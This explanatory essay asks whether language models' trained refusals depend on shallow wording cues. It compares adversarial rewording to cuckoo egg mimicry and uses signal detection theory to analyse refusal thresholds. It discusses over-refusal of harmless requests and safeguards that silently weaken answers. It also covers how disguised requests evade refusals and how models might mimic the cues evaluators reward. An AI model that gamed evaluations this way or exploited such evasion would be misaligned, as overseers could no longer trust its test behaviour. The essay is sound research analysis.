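# Do trained refusals in language models depend on shallow cues that adversaries can mimic?

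## What cues, mimics and trained refusals are

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests. A model should refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour but still explain how to get rid of rats in a cellar. The training mostly works on plain cases like these, but it is less clear what the models have learned from it. They may have learned to recognise harm, or to recognise the words and phrasings that harmful requests tend to contain. These two possibilities would lead to nearly the same refusals on ordinary requests, but quite different ones when somebody chooses the words carefully.

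Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals since the 1860s. A bird cannot check directly whether an egg is its own or whether an insect will sting, so it relies on a few visible features, and other species have evolved to display those features. Biologists therefore devised experiments to find out which feature an animal responds to, and the same logic can be used to test language models. Any likeness between birds and models still needs its own evidence, because the bird's rule was shaped by evolution and experience and the model's by training on text.

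### A nest and a chat

The common cuckoo is a brood parasite that lays its eggs in the nests of other species, such as the Oriental reed warbler, which then raise the young. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025) report in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* that the warblers got rid of most foreign eggs that looked unlike their own and kept every lookalike.

The warbler here is the *receiver*, the one who reads a situation and responds to it. The colour and spotting of the egg are *cues*, features that the receiver uses to decide. The cuckoo is the *mimic*: it presents the cues of something else and gets the response that belongs to that other thing. The warbler's own egg is the *original*. (Biologists call the original "the model", which would cause endless confusion in a discussion of language models.)

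In a chat, the language model is the receiver. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of one user who asks how to shoot someone and another who asks where to shoot a good photo. The shared word "shoot" is a cue, and a model that refuses both questions is basing its decision on that word. A mimic in a chat is a person who wants harmful help and words the request to resemble a harmless one. The photographer is not a mimic, because the resemblance to a harmful question is unintentional.

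Some biologists use "cue" more narrowly. *The Evolutionary Importance of Cues in Protective Mimicry* distinguishes signals, which evolved mainly because of how predators respond to them, from cues, which evolved mainly for other reasons but which predators use anyway. For example, an ant's body shape results from how ants live and develop, but predators have learned that things with that shape bite, and some spiders have evolved the same shape. Violent words in a request are also cues in this narrow sense, because people write them to say what they want and the model's reaction is a side effect. From here on, "cue" means any feature that a receiver uses to decide how to respond, whatever the feature's origin.

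According to *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, a mimic's resemblance only has to be good enough to fool the receiver. What the mimic must copy therefore depends on which cues the receiver checks. If a host checks only the colour of an egg, a parasite's egg can differ from the host's in every other way.

### How training produces a refusal

A language model is first pretrained to continue text from an enormous collection of writing. Pretraining alone produces few refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions. The version with only pretraining gave harmful answers to about 69% of them, while the version Meta had also trained for safety gave none.

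That further training is *safety tuning*. In its simplest form it uses pairs, each made of a request and the response the developer would like to see. Harmful requests come with refusals and harmless requests come with answers, and the training adjusts the model until the desired response becomes probable given the request. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum:

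total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with answers)

The loss is large when the model assigns the desired response a low probability, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of refusing relative to answering. Other methods have the model write its own responses and then reward the good ones. Training a model to refuse doesn't take much data. Kim and Kim mixed 256 safety examples with 1,024 ordinary ones, and a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B tuned on the mixture complied with about 2% of the requests in two collections of harmful prompts.

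Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but nothing in a pair marks which part of the request made it harmful. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The harm lies in the fakery, but training also links the refusal to "create a video" and "can you help me" because they appear in the same request. A model can fit every pair it sees while relying on any feature that the harmful requests happen to share.

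A further difficulty, which no choice of pairs removes, is that the same request can be made with harmless or harmful intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally taught its models a "refusal boundary", by which they either complied fully or refused outright, depending on the user's intent. The paper calls the result brittle where the intent is obscure, and from GPT-5 onwards OpenAI has moved towards judging whether the model's output is safe. The shorter public version, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, uses the case of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a Fourth of July party or building explosives, and even a perfect reader of the request could not tell which. The question of whether refusal tracks harm can therefore only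 be about harm that the request and its context give evidence of.

In a *refusal*, the model states that it will not help. Training can also produce *suppression*, in which the model reduces some behaviour or its use of some knowledge without saying so, and gives a vaguer or weaker answer than it could have. Safeguards in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, had a similar effect. They "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models, according to Anthropic's system card for the model, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic later wrote that launching Fable 5 with invisible safeguards had been "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Whether training or a separate filter does the limiting makes little difference to users, who get a poorer answer without being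 told. The lack of notice makes a mimic's task somewhat harder, because a visible refusal would at least show which wording failed. It also means that safety measurements based on counting refusals miss suppression.

### What makes a cue shallow

A *shallow cue* is a feature that usually accompanies harm but that somebody can add or remove without changing the harm. This is a definition one can test. Take a request, change the feature, keep the harm the same, and see whether the response changes. The size of the change is the *cue dependence*:

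cue dependence = (refusal rate with the cue) − (refusal rate without it), at equal harm

A cue's effect on refusal can range from zero, where it makes no difference, to one, where it alone decides whether the model refuses. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured something close to this in eight fairly small open models. They took harmful prompts that all eight had answered and appended one harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points, although the requests were no more harmful. In harmless prompts that the models had refused, swapping one word for a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points.

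The "at equal harm" condition is awkward to apply because someone has to judge whether an edit changes the harm. Replacing a word with a synonym usually doesn't change it. Deleting a phrase such as "without getting caught" changes what the user is asking for, so Zhang and colleagues keep such deletions separate from their meaning-preserving edits. That phrase is a fairly good cue, but it isn't shallow. A shallow cue can also be subtle. For example, the grammatical form of a sentence is a shallow cue if a user can change it and still ask for exactly the same thing.

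"Shallow" also has another sense in the technical literature. Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when tuning has changed the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its *answer* (a token is a word or a piece of one). In their tests, the tuned Llama model began 96% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the tuned and untuned models differed far more in those opening tokens than later on. *ShallowDefend (2026)* still uses the word this way and treats it as established that current alignment is shallow.

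A model can have either property without the other. If a model judged every request correctly but expressed that judgment only in its opening words, its refusals would not depend on a shallow cue, yet Qi and colleagues would call its alignment shallow. Another model might refuse from the first sentence to the last because the request contained the word "kill". It would depend on a shallow cue, but its alignment would not be shallow in their sense. From here on, "shallow" describes features of what the receiver reads, not the opening words of an answer.

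### Two ways to be wrong

A receiver that must accept or reject can make two errors. A *false refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request, like a host bird throwing out its own egg. *Missed harm* is compliance with a harmful request, like the host accepting a parasite's egg. *Egg Retrieval as a Cognitive Indicator in Cuckoo Hosts* notes that both errors seriously harm the bird.

AI companies report how models respond to harmful requests separately from false refusals, which are usually called over-refusals, Anthropic's term. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 reliably gave harmless responses to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. According to Anthropic, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests to the company's coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor did, but it also refused more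 of the harmless ones.

That last pattern, with fewer missed harms and more false refusals, is what one would expect if a developer simply made a model more cautious. If the model relies on a shallow cue, we should instead expect both errors at once, and we can predict from the cue where they will occur. Suppose a model refuses only requests that contain a violent word, and that 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones contain one. On everyday traffic the model would do fairly well, missing 10% of harmful requests and wrongly refusing 5% of harmless ones. The false refusals would all fall on people such as photographers, gamers and crime novelists, who use violent words for harmless reasons. An adversary who had worked out the rule would send only harmful requests without violent words, and the model would miss all of them. Making the model stricter about violent words would add false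 refusals without stopping the adversary.

False refusals alone are weak evidence of a shallow cue, because an overcautious model makes them too. Their pattern matters more than their number. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested models of that year on safe prompts that sound unsafe, along with unsafe counterparts. The false refusals clustered around safety-related words used in innocent senses. They attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models had become too sensitive to particular words. That is a plausible explanation of the false refusals, but testing whether the same words also explain why models fail to refuse some harmful requests would require harmful requests that lack those words.

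### Who imitates whom

A user who mimics cues to deceive a model usually wants acceptance, like the cuckoo, but mimicry can also aim at rejection. Birds leave the harmless hoverfly alone because it looks like a wasp. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface (2026)* describes the equivalent for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Somebody plants warning language in the material an agent reads, and the agent holds back from safe work. If a model responds to cues of danger, people can exploit it by adding those cues as well as by leaving them out.

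The model can also be the possible mimic, with the evaluator as the receiver. Evaluators can't observe how a model will behave in every situation it will ever meet, so they treat its conduct in tests, such as its refusals, tone and stated reasons, as cues to the rest of its behavior. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Sonnet 5, for instance, rests on measures of how well the model follows the company's written principles, how it resists misuse and how often it takes risky actions on its own initiative. A model might score well on measures like these without having the disposition that normally produces good scores.

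A model could mimic the cues that evaluators look for without intending to. Cuckoo eggs came to resemble host eggs because hosts threw out the ones that looked wrong, and the lineages that laid better copies survived. Training that rewards whatever evaluators approve of could work in the same way. This is only a possibility, though, and the most common explanation of good behaviour in a test is presumably that the model behaves well. The evaluator can also be software. *When Refusal Looks Safe (2026)* reports that guard models, separate classifiers that label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless, sometimes treat refusal wording in an answer as a sign that the answer is harmless.

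A model's reliance on a shallow cue can mislead an evaluator even when no adversary is involved. If a model refuses because prompts contain certain words, it will pass a test in which every harmful prompt contains those words, even though it may comply with harmful prompts that don't.

### Three possible answers

Kim and Kim treat a request as the sum of two signals, one for what the user means and one for the surface wording. They offer this as an aid to thought and don't claim that a model's internals divide so neatly. The distinction makes it easier to ask whether trained refusals depend on the meaning of a request or on its wording.

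1. Refusal tracks harm. If the wording changes and the harm does not, refusals should stay the same. If the harm changes and the wording barely does, refusals should change.
2. Refusal tracks surface cues. Then the wording should move refusals even at equal harm, and a change in harm that leaves the cues alone should do nothing.
3. Refusal needs some of both. Changes in either should then matter, and the effect of one may depend on the other.

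The last answer covers at least two mechanisms. Harm and wording might each add to a total, with the model refusing once the total is high enough. Or the model might represent the harm whatever the wording, but refuse only when the wording is of a familiar kind. *Mood Matters (2026)* reports results that point towards the second mechanism. When the grammatical form of a request changed, a model's internal representation of harmful intent stayed stable but its refusals did not. This doesn't settle the question, because information can be present inside a model without affecting what the model does.

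The answer may also differ between models, or between weapons and fraud within the same model. Each test needs two kinds of comparison. Changing the wording while keeping the harm equal can give evidence against the first answer, but it cannot distinguish the second from the third. That requires changing the harm while keeping the wording as similar as possible.

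## Why a cheap cue can be the best choice, and when a mimic defeats it

A bird that judges eggs by their colour and spots may be doing the best it can. Waiting to see what hatches would be too late, because a cuckoo chick throws the host's own eggs out of the nest within hours of hatching. Receivers in this position have to act on evidence that is easy to get but sometimes wrong. There is a fairly exact answer to how strict they should be, and it also explains how a good mimic can make a cue almost worthless.

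The answer comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed to separate information from noise in communication systems. In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve applied it to animals that have to accept or reject others, such as insects guarding a nest against strangers. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), a review that Reeve co-wrote, explains that the cues of wanted and unwanted individuals overlap, so a stricter receiver accepts fewer unwanted individuals but rejects more wanted ones.

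### When to reject

Suppose a language model gives every request a score x on some cue, and let p be the share of requests that are harmful. At any given score, the expected costs of refusing and of answering are in proportion to:

refusing: (1 − p) × (frequency of x among harmless requests) × (cost of a false refusal)

answering: p × (frequency of x among harmful requests) × (cost of missed harm)

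The model does best to refuse whenever answering would cost more, which gives the rule:

refuse when (frequency of x among harmful requests) / (frequency of x among harmless requests) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of missed harm)

The left side is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the same rule in terms of payoffs instead of costs, and calls a receiver that follows it an "ideal observer". The cue only has to turn up more often when there is harm, even if it has no causal connection with harm.

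Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996), in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism determine whether reed warblers should accept*, applied this reasoning to a common cuckoo host. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, gives the arithmetic. An average nest holds four eggs, and the cuckoo replaces one with its own. A host that accepts the cuckoo's egg raises none of its own young. A host that tries to reject a lookalike picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and also raises none. The other 70% of the time, it removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5. Trying to reject therefore saves an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs per parasitised nest.

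But the same suspicious bird sometimes throws out eggs when no cuckoo has visited, and then it keeps about 3.6 eggs instead of 4. A suspicious bird therefore gains 1.75 eggs if a cuckoo has visited and loses 0.4 if not, so suspicion is worthwhile only when 1.75 × p is greater than 0.4 × (1 − p), which means cuckoos have visited more than 19% of nests. This assumes that birds make mistakes equally often in both kinds of nest. Across Britain, cuckoos visit about 6% of reed warbler nests, and the warblers accepted 97% of the lookalike eggs that researchers added. When the researchers also placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the birds rejected the egg in 56% of cases, because it looked the same as before but was now more likely to be a cuckoo's.

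The rule has decent support in other animals. Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cited Reeve's models, 45 of which derived a prediction from them. About 80% of those 45 reported results that agreed with the prediction, and 9% reported results that disagreed. However, most of the papers concern nest-mate recognition in social insects and mainly test which way a threshold moves. In one exception, paper wasps living with a parasitic wasp made more errors of *both* kinds, which a change of threshold alone can't explain. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite may be interfering with the wasps' ability to discriminate.

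### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical model decides whether to refuse a request using only a score for how threatening its wording is. All the numbers here are invented. Scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 for harmless requests and on 2 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. One request in a hundred is harmful, and answering a harmful request counts as 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

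The right side of the rule is then 99 × 1/50 = 1.98. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie a distance d apart, the likelihood ratio at score x is e^(dx − d²/2). Taking logarithms turns the rule into a simple threshold:

refuse when x > d/2 + ln(1.98)/d

With d = 2, the threshold is 1 + 0.34, or about 1.34. The model misses 26% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 9% of the harmless ones. If a false refusal counts as one unit of loss, the errors in 10,000 requests add up to about 2,200 units, and no other threshold on this cue gives a lower total. The total would be 5,000 for a model that answers everything and 9,900 for one that refuses everything.

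If people who want harmful help learn to phrase their requests more innocently, and the average score of harmful requests falls from 2 to 0.5, a model that keeps its threshold at 1.34 misses 80% of those requests. The formula now gives a best threshold of about 1.62, which makes the model more lenient, because the cue has become so uninformative that acting on it mostly means refusing harmless users. At this new threshold, the model misses 87% of harmful requests, while false refusals fall to 5%. The total loss from errors barely changes, falling from about 4,890 units to about 4,860.

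The table gives the best threshold for mimics of different quality, on the assumption that every harmful request comes from a mimic equally good.

| Distance between harmful and harmless scores | Best threshold | Missed harm | False refusals | Cost of errors per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.17 | 3% | 1.5% | 300 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 26% | 9% | 2,200 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 57% | 12% | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 87% | 5% | 4,900 |
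| 0.25 | 2.86 | over 99% | 0.2% | 5,000 |

The receiver should be slightly stricter when mimicry is intermediate, and more lenient only when it is good. False refusals peak in the middle of the table. Rodriguez-Girones and Lotem (1999), in *How to detect a cuckoo egg*, derived the same pattern for birds. Hosts are expected to throw out their own eggs by mistake when the parasite's mimicry is intermediate, but not when it is very good or very poor. A fall in false refusals therefore isn't always good news, because the receiver may have stopped using a bad cue rather than found a better one.

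The drift towards acceptance depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a false refusal. If it were 500 times as bad, the right side of the rule would be below 1, and the mimic would push the best threshold towards refusal instead. That threshold would refuse 42% of harmless requests before the mimic appeared and more than 99% afterwards. For the gravest harms, the model should therefore refuse nearly everything on the topic once a mimic defeats the cue, which protects people from the mimic but makes the model useless on that topic to everybody else.

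Moving the threshold does not repair the loss in either case. At the original costs, a model that brought the share of harmful requests it misses back down to 26% would have to refuse 56% of harmless ones, and the total cost would be higher than if it refused nothing. The receiver needs a cue that the mimic has not copied. A new cue as informative as the old one used to be would bring the cost back to about 2,200. Biologists have seen receivers escape the trade-off in a similar way. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a host whose eggs fall into distinct visual categories made fewer errors of both kinds than hosts whose eggs vary continuously.

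### How training finds shortcuts

Training can produce a refusal rule of this kind in a language model even though nobody writes it in. This can happen through *shortcut learning*, in which a system learns a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere.

A model can fit every training pair by relying on wording that the harmful requests share, as with the fake testimonial video. If the wording and the harm always appear together, the loss is the same whichever one the model relies on. The model then probably learns whichever is easier to pick up from what it absorbed in pretraining. If the two appear apart in 2 of every 100 pairs, the loss favours relying on harm, but only through those pairs.

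The loss also implicitly sets a threshold for refusal. In the weighted loss of Xue and colleagues, α is the weight on refusing harmful requests. A model that perfectly minimised this loss would give refusal the higher probability whenever the likelihood ratio exceeded (1 − α)/α, so an α of about 0.34 would give the worked example's threshold of 1.98. α therefore represents both the relative seriousness of the two errors and the share of harmful requests, and the developer has to choose it before any mimic has responded to the model.

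Shortcuts can be more accurate than robust features, as long as nobody interferes. *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (Rademaker, Bengio and François, 2019) reproduces a mathematical example from Tsipras and colleagues. With some numbers filled in, the example has a classifier that can use one robust feature, which gives the right answer 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is a noisy number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the right answer. A single weak feature is right about 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels the noise, and the average is right more than 99% of the time. Training for accuracy will therefore put most of the weight on the weak features. An adversary can then shift each of them by 0.06 in the wrong direction, a change too small to notice in any one of them, and the average will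 be wrong more than 99% of the time.

A user who rewords a request usually makes a few large changes instead of thousands of tiny ones, so the example doesn't closely match attacks on chatbots. But it does show that good results on ordinary inputs are no evidence of robustness, because the fragile classifier gets the better results.

Some birds also seem to rely on simple cues. According to *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020), several species of thrush mainly reject eggs that are browner than their own, and tend to accept eggs that differ just as much but are more blue-green. Coarse cues may also have a more general explanation. *The evolution of lossy compression* argues on theoretical grounds that predators evolve to tell toxic prey from harmless prey but tend not to make fine distinctions among the toxic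 kinds. A harmless mimic then only has to resemble a toxic species about as closely as toxic species resemble each other. If this applied to refusals, a model trained to refuse many different kinds of harm would rely on loose cues that harmless requests would match more easily.

### Immune cells and altered images

Rademaker and colleagues worked out a closer link between artificial receivers and living ones, in this case classifiers and T cells. Classifiers can be fooled by *adversarial examples*, inputs that somebody has altered slightly to cause an error, such as a picture of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon. T cells are immune cells that should respond to foreign molecules and ignore the body's own.

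Molecules attach to receptors on the T cell's surface, and foreign ones tend to stay attached for longer. The cell can't time each attachment and only has access to totals across its roughly 30,000 receptors. This leaves it open to *antagonism*, in which many molecules that attach only briefly can stop the cell from responding to foreign ones that are still present. In the mapping, a receptor with its molecule corresponds to a pixel, and the whole mixture of molecules corresponds to a picture. The concentration of a signalling chemical inside the cell corresponds to the classifier's score, and the antagonists correspond to the adversary's alterations.

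Because the mapping is mathematical, a standard attack on image classifiers can also be applied to the cell. The attack changes every input by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction lowers the score most. In the simplest model of the cell, the score is the average attachment time. Suppose that 100 foreign molecules are attached for one unit of time each and that 10,000 receptors are empty. An attack of size 0.01 shortens each foreign attachment by 0.01 and gives every empty receptor a very weak, very brief attachment. Although no change exceeds 0.01, the average falls from 1 to 0.5, which reproduces the known effect of antagonism.

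Real T cells have a partial defence called *kinetic proofreading*. A receptor has to pass through several chemical steps before it signals, so a molecule that detaches early contributes almost nothing. In a version of the model with proofreading, the same attack lowers the score by only 2%. Rademaker and colleagues added an equivalent step to a small network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. They passed every pixel through a function that turns faint greys almost black and leaves bright pixels bright, and this filtered out the attack.

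Tiny changes spread across the whole input no longer fooled the defended systems, but a few large changes still could. The digits altered this way were ambiguous to people too, so the defence had shifted successful attacks from meaningless changes to meaningful ones. Similarly, the strongest antagonists of T cells attach for slightly less time than is needed to trigger a response. With a comparable defence for refusals, a mimic could fool the model only by making it unclear whether the request is harmful, not by changing the request's tone.

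That extrapolates from experiments on pairs of digits, using very small networks with a single hidden layer. Text also differs from images, since a word can't be changed by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can. The mathematics is discouraging too, because some antagonism is unavoidable if a cell treats all its receptors alike and responds to the quality of molecules regardless of their number.

### Where the comparison with animals weakens

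The trade-off between errors carries over easily from birds to language models because it follows from overlapping cues, not from anything specific to birds. Mimics can exploit cues in both cases, though the circumstances of the contest are quite different.

A cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season and loses each one that a host rejects, whereas someone who wants harmful help from a chatbot can reword a refused request and try again within a minute. If a model missed 26% of harmful requests and attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can make repeated attempts harder, for instance by having the model refuse more readily once an account has been flagged, much as the warblers rejected eggs more readily when they saw the stuffed cuckoo. Still, an error rate low enough to protect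 a bird well may do little to stop a person who keeps trying.

Hosts also differ from one another. Each warbler learns what its own eggs look like, and some birds reject eggs more readily than others. In species with egg signatures, a forgery that matches one female's eggs will fail with her neighbour. Copies of a language model are identical, so a wording that works on one copy should work on all of them, and people can pass it on. It may also work on other models, since Rademaker and colleagues note that adversarial examples often transfer between algorithms.

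A developer can respond to a new mimic faster than a host bird can. At Wicken Fen in England, cuckoos visited 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 and between 2% and 6% in the mid-1990s. Over the same period, the share of nests at which the warblers rejected eggs unlike their own fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change and thinks individual birds were adjusting their behaviour. A developer can collect examples of a successful disguise, retrain the model within weeks and replace every copy at once. How much this helps depends on what the model learns from the new examples. If it only shifts its threshold on the old cue, the worked example applies again and the developer has gained little.

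The animal work is therefore a good guide to which errors to expect and how to find the cue behind them, but a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed or who will win in the end.

### Proposals that borrow from biology

*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes "safe-by-coevolution", in which an AI system acquires safety through continual exposure to threats, as an immune system acquires protection. A fast model would respond in real time and a slower one would check its reasoning. A simulated environment, the "safety wind tunnel", would keep attacking both models, and each new kind of attack would be used in further training. The argument for lasting safety has the form of a mathematical induction, in which the system starts within a verified safety margin and stays safe because every upgrade keeps it within that margin. If something went badly wrong, developers would halt the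 system and rebuild it from a verified checkpoint.

This paper and its conference version, *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*, are position papers that propose a plan. The defence that Rademaker and colleagues borrowed is far more modest, but they built it and it stopped a specific attack. The induction also depends on reliably checking that a system is within its margin. The checker is a receiver too, and has to rely on cues that an unsafe system might also display.

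Coevolution doesn't reliably end well for the defender. Davies describes a stable outcome in which the cuckoo lays a good copy of the host's egg and the host does best to accept it. The host species can survive this because most nests never receive a cuckoo's egg. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that biological systems can tolerate individual failures, whereas a single failure of an advanced AI system could be irreversible.

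*A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* deals with prey that a predator has already noticed. According to the paper, a sufficiently close mimic can remain almost indistinguishable from the original even when the predator takes more time to gather and process information. A similar limit applies to the popular idea of improving refusals by letting the model think for longer before it answers. Longer reasoning about a disguised request can help only if the request, or its context, still contains some evidence of harm.

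## Experiments on which cues animals respond to

A bird could recognise a foreign egg by its colour, spots, size or shape, and in nature these features often vary together. To test them separately, biologists make *dummies*, artificial stimuli such as painted eggs or cardboard heads. Ideally, the biologist presents two dummies that differ in only one feature and counts the responses to each. If the responses differ, that feature must have caused the difference. Biologists have been discovering problems with this comparison since the 1930s.

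### Red bellies and red spots

In spring the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, turns red underneath and defends a territory against other males. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes putting dummies into more than 20 of these territories. The owners attacked dummies with red undersides much more intensely than dummies without red. Even a crude shape with a red belly provoked attacks, while a lifelike fish without one had little effect.

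Tinbergen called such a feature a *sign stimulus*, meaning one of the few parts of a situation that release an innate response. Sign stimuli can involve position and posture as well as color. A dummy with a red back had much less effect than one with a red belly. Males fought a dummy held head down, but when Tinbergen held the same dummy head up, they led it to the nest as if it were a female.

*The Effects of Male Nuptial Coloration On Stickleback Aggression* later re-examined the claim that red provokes attack and found that territorial males, on the whole, bit a dummy without red more than one with it. The proposed explanation is that red intimidates rivals as well as provoking them. One of Tinbergen's own experiments fits this. When he replaced the owner of a territory with a red dummy, the dummy held back neighbours who were trying to move in, while dummies without red barely did. The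 evidence therefore still supports the claim that red affects rival males, but not that it generally makes them attack more.

The most famous dummy experiment tested herring gull chicks, which peck at a red patch on the parent's yellow bill to get food. The ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had shown chicks two stuffed heads, one with the patch painted yellow. Tinbergen reports that two chicks from the nest pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Tinbergen then used cardboard heads with patches of various colours. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks cite the result as proof that chicks prefer red.

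Tinbergen blamed his mistake of showing the red-patched head more often than the others, and he later adjusted his figures to allow for it. Eventually he described an experiment in which every head appeared equally often, although he never carried it out. According to Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, ten Cate found the discrepancies by comparing the publications with the data sheets Tinbergen left in Leiden when he moved to Oxford. In John Whitfield's 2009 news report for *Nature*, ten Cate said that the small successive changes added up to a big one.

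Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the heads. The red patch was the chicks' favourite when they saw all the patches equally often, but not when they saw it more often than the others, because they lost interest in the head they saw most. The other heads kept the same order in both versions. Tinbergen was therefore right about the chicks' preference, though his original experiment hadn't shown it. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that even natural differences in the size of the spot strongly affect how much chicks beg.

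Someone testing a language model can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for each prompt, as long as the system keeps no memory between conversations. If the prompts share a conversation, their order and frequency may affect the results, as they did with the chicks.

### How a test can miss a cue

An earlier researcher, Leiner, had found that female sticklebacks would still follow males in red light, where they could not make out the red belly, and concluded that the colour had no function. Tinbergen objected that the experiment only showed that the females did not depend on colour *alone*. The male's zigzag dance and other cues might have been enough without it. His account amounts to a sum:

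response if (motivation + dance + red belly) > threshold

Suppose the threshold is 5, and motivation contributes 3, the dance 3 and the red belly 2. The total is 8, and removing the red leaves 6, so the female still responds and the colour seems irrelevant. If her motivation is only 1, the total is 6 with the red belly and 4 without it, so the colour decides whether she responds. Tinbergen therefore recommended testing animals of moderate motivation with dummies that lacked some of the other cues.

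The same mistake is easy to make with refusals. If harm and alarming wording both make a refusal more likely, a model may refuse flagrantly harmful requests with or without the alarming words. Researchers who tested only such requests might conclude that wording doesn't matter, even though it may decide many borderline cases.

Male grayling butterflies can see colour but do not use it when chasing females. They chased Tinbergen's paper butterflies equally eagerly whatever the colour, so for a long time he thought the species was colour-blind. Yet when the same butterflies looked for food, they strongly preferred yellow and blue. A dummy experiment can therefore show which cues control one response, but not what else the animal can perceive. Similarly, a language model might refuse two requests because they share a word, yet correctly identify the harmless one if asked.

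### Stronger than the real thing

A *supernormal stimulus* is an exaggerated stimulus that produces a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. Tinbergen offered gull chicks a red knitting needle with three white bands, and they pecked at it more than at an accurate model of a parent's head. Some small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy egg with black polka dots, even though it was so big they kept sliding off.

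This is better evidence that chicks respond to particular features than an ordinary dummy provides. The knitting needle looks far less like a parent than the accurate head does, yet the chicks preferred it. They must be responding to some features that the needle has in a stronger form, such as its colour and contrast, and not to the overall likeness. If chicks ignore a head without a red patch, the reason could be that it looks less like a parent overall.

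Such a rule could have evolved because, among the things that chicks normally meet, a stronger version of the cue may always have been at least as likely to belong to a parent. Nests contained no knitting needles, so natural selection did not act against chicks that would prefer one. A language model's training data could similarly lack cases where a strong cue is misleading. If more alarming words went with more refusals throughout the data, the model might refuse a harmless text full of those words more reliably than a calmly worded request for something dangerous. Such a result would be strong evidence that its refusals follow a shallow cue.

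### Spots on a swallow's egg

The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, decorated about 200 fake eggs, including square and giant ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony. Researchers who study cuckoo hosts usually just add one foreign egg to a nest and come back a few days later to see whether it is still there.

Hosts can be very good at rejecting foreign eggs. In *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*, the three species rejected blue model eggs at 25 of 28, 32 of 36 and 16 of 16 nests. Two of the species also received red model eggs and rejected them at 10 of 13 and 14 of 17 nests. These rates show that buntings recognise foreign eggs, but finding out which feature they use requires eggs that differ in only one feature.

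Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows*, made such pairs for barn swallows, whose own eggs are white with dark red spots. They used white budgerigar eggs, clay copies of them and round clay eggs, and drew dark red spots on some of each kind with a marker pen. They put one egg into each of 122 nests in two areas of Hainan Island, China, and waited six days. They counted an egg as rejected if it had disappeared or if the birds had buried it or visibly pecked it.

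Earlier studies had found that swallows on the island rejected nearly half of the eggs that looked unlike their own. In the new experiment, the swallows in both areas rejected foreign eggs less often when the eggs had spots inked on them than when they were plain (p = 0.023 at 100 nests and p = 0.049 at 22). The second result is weak by itself, but it agrees with the first. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the spots' pattern from that of their colour or contrast.

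They also conclude that shape isn't a major cue, but the evidence for this is weaker. The swallows rejected the round eggs more often than the others, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073). With only 27 round eggs, a real effect of shape could easily have gone undetected.

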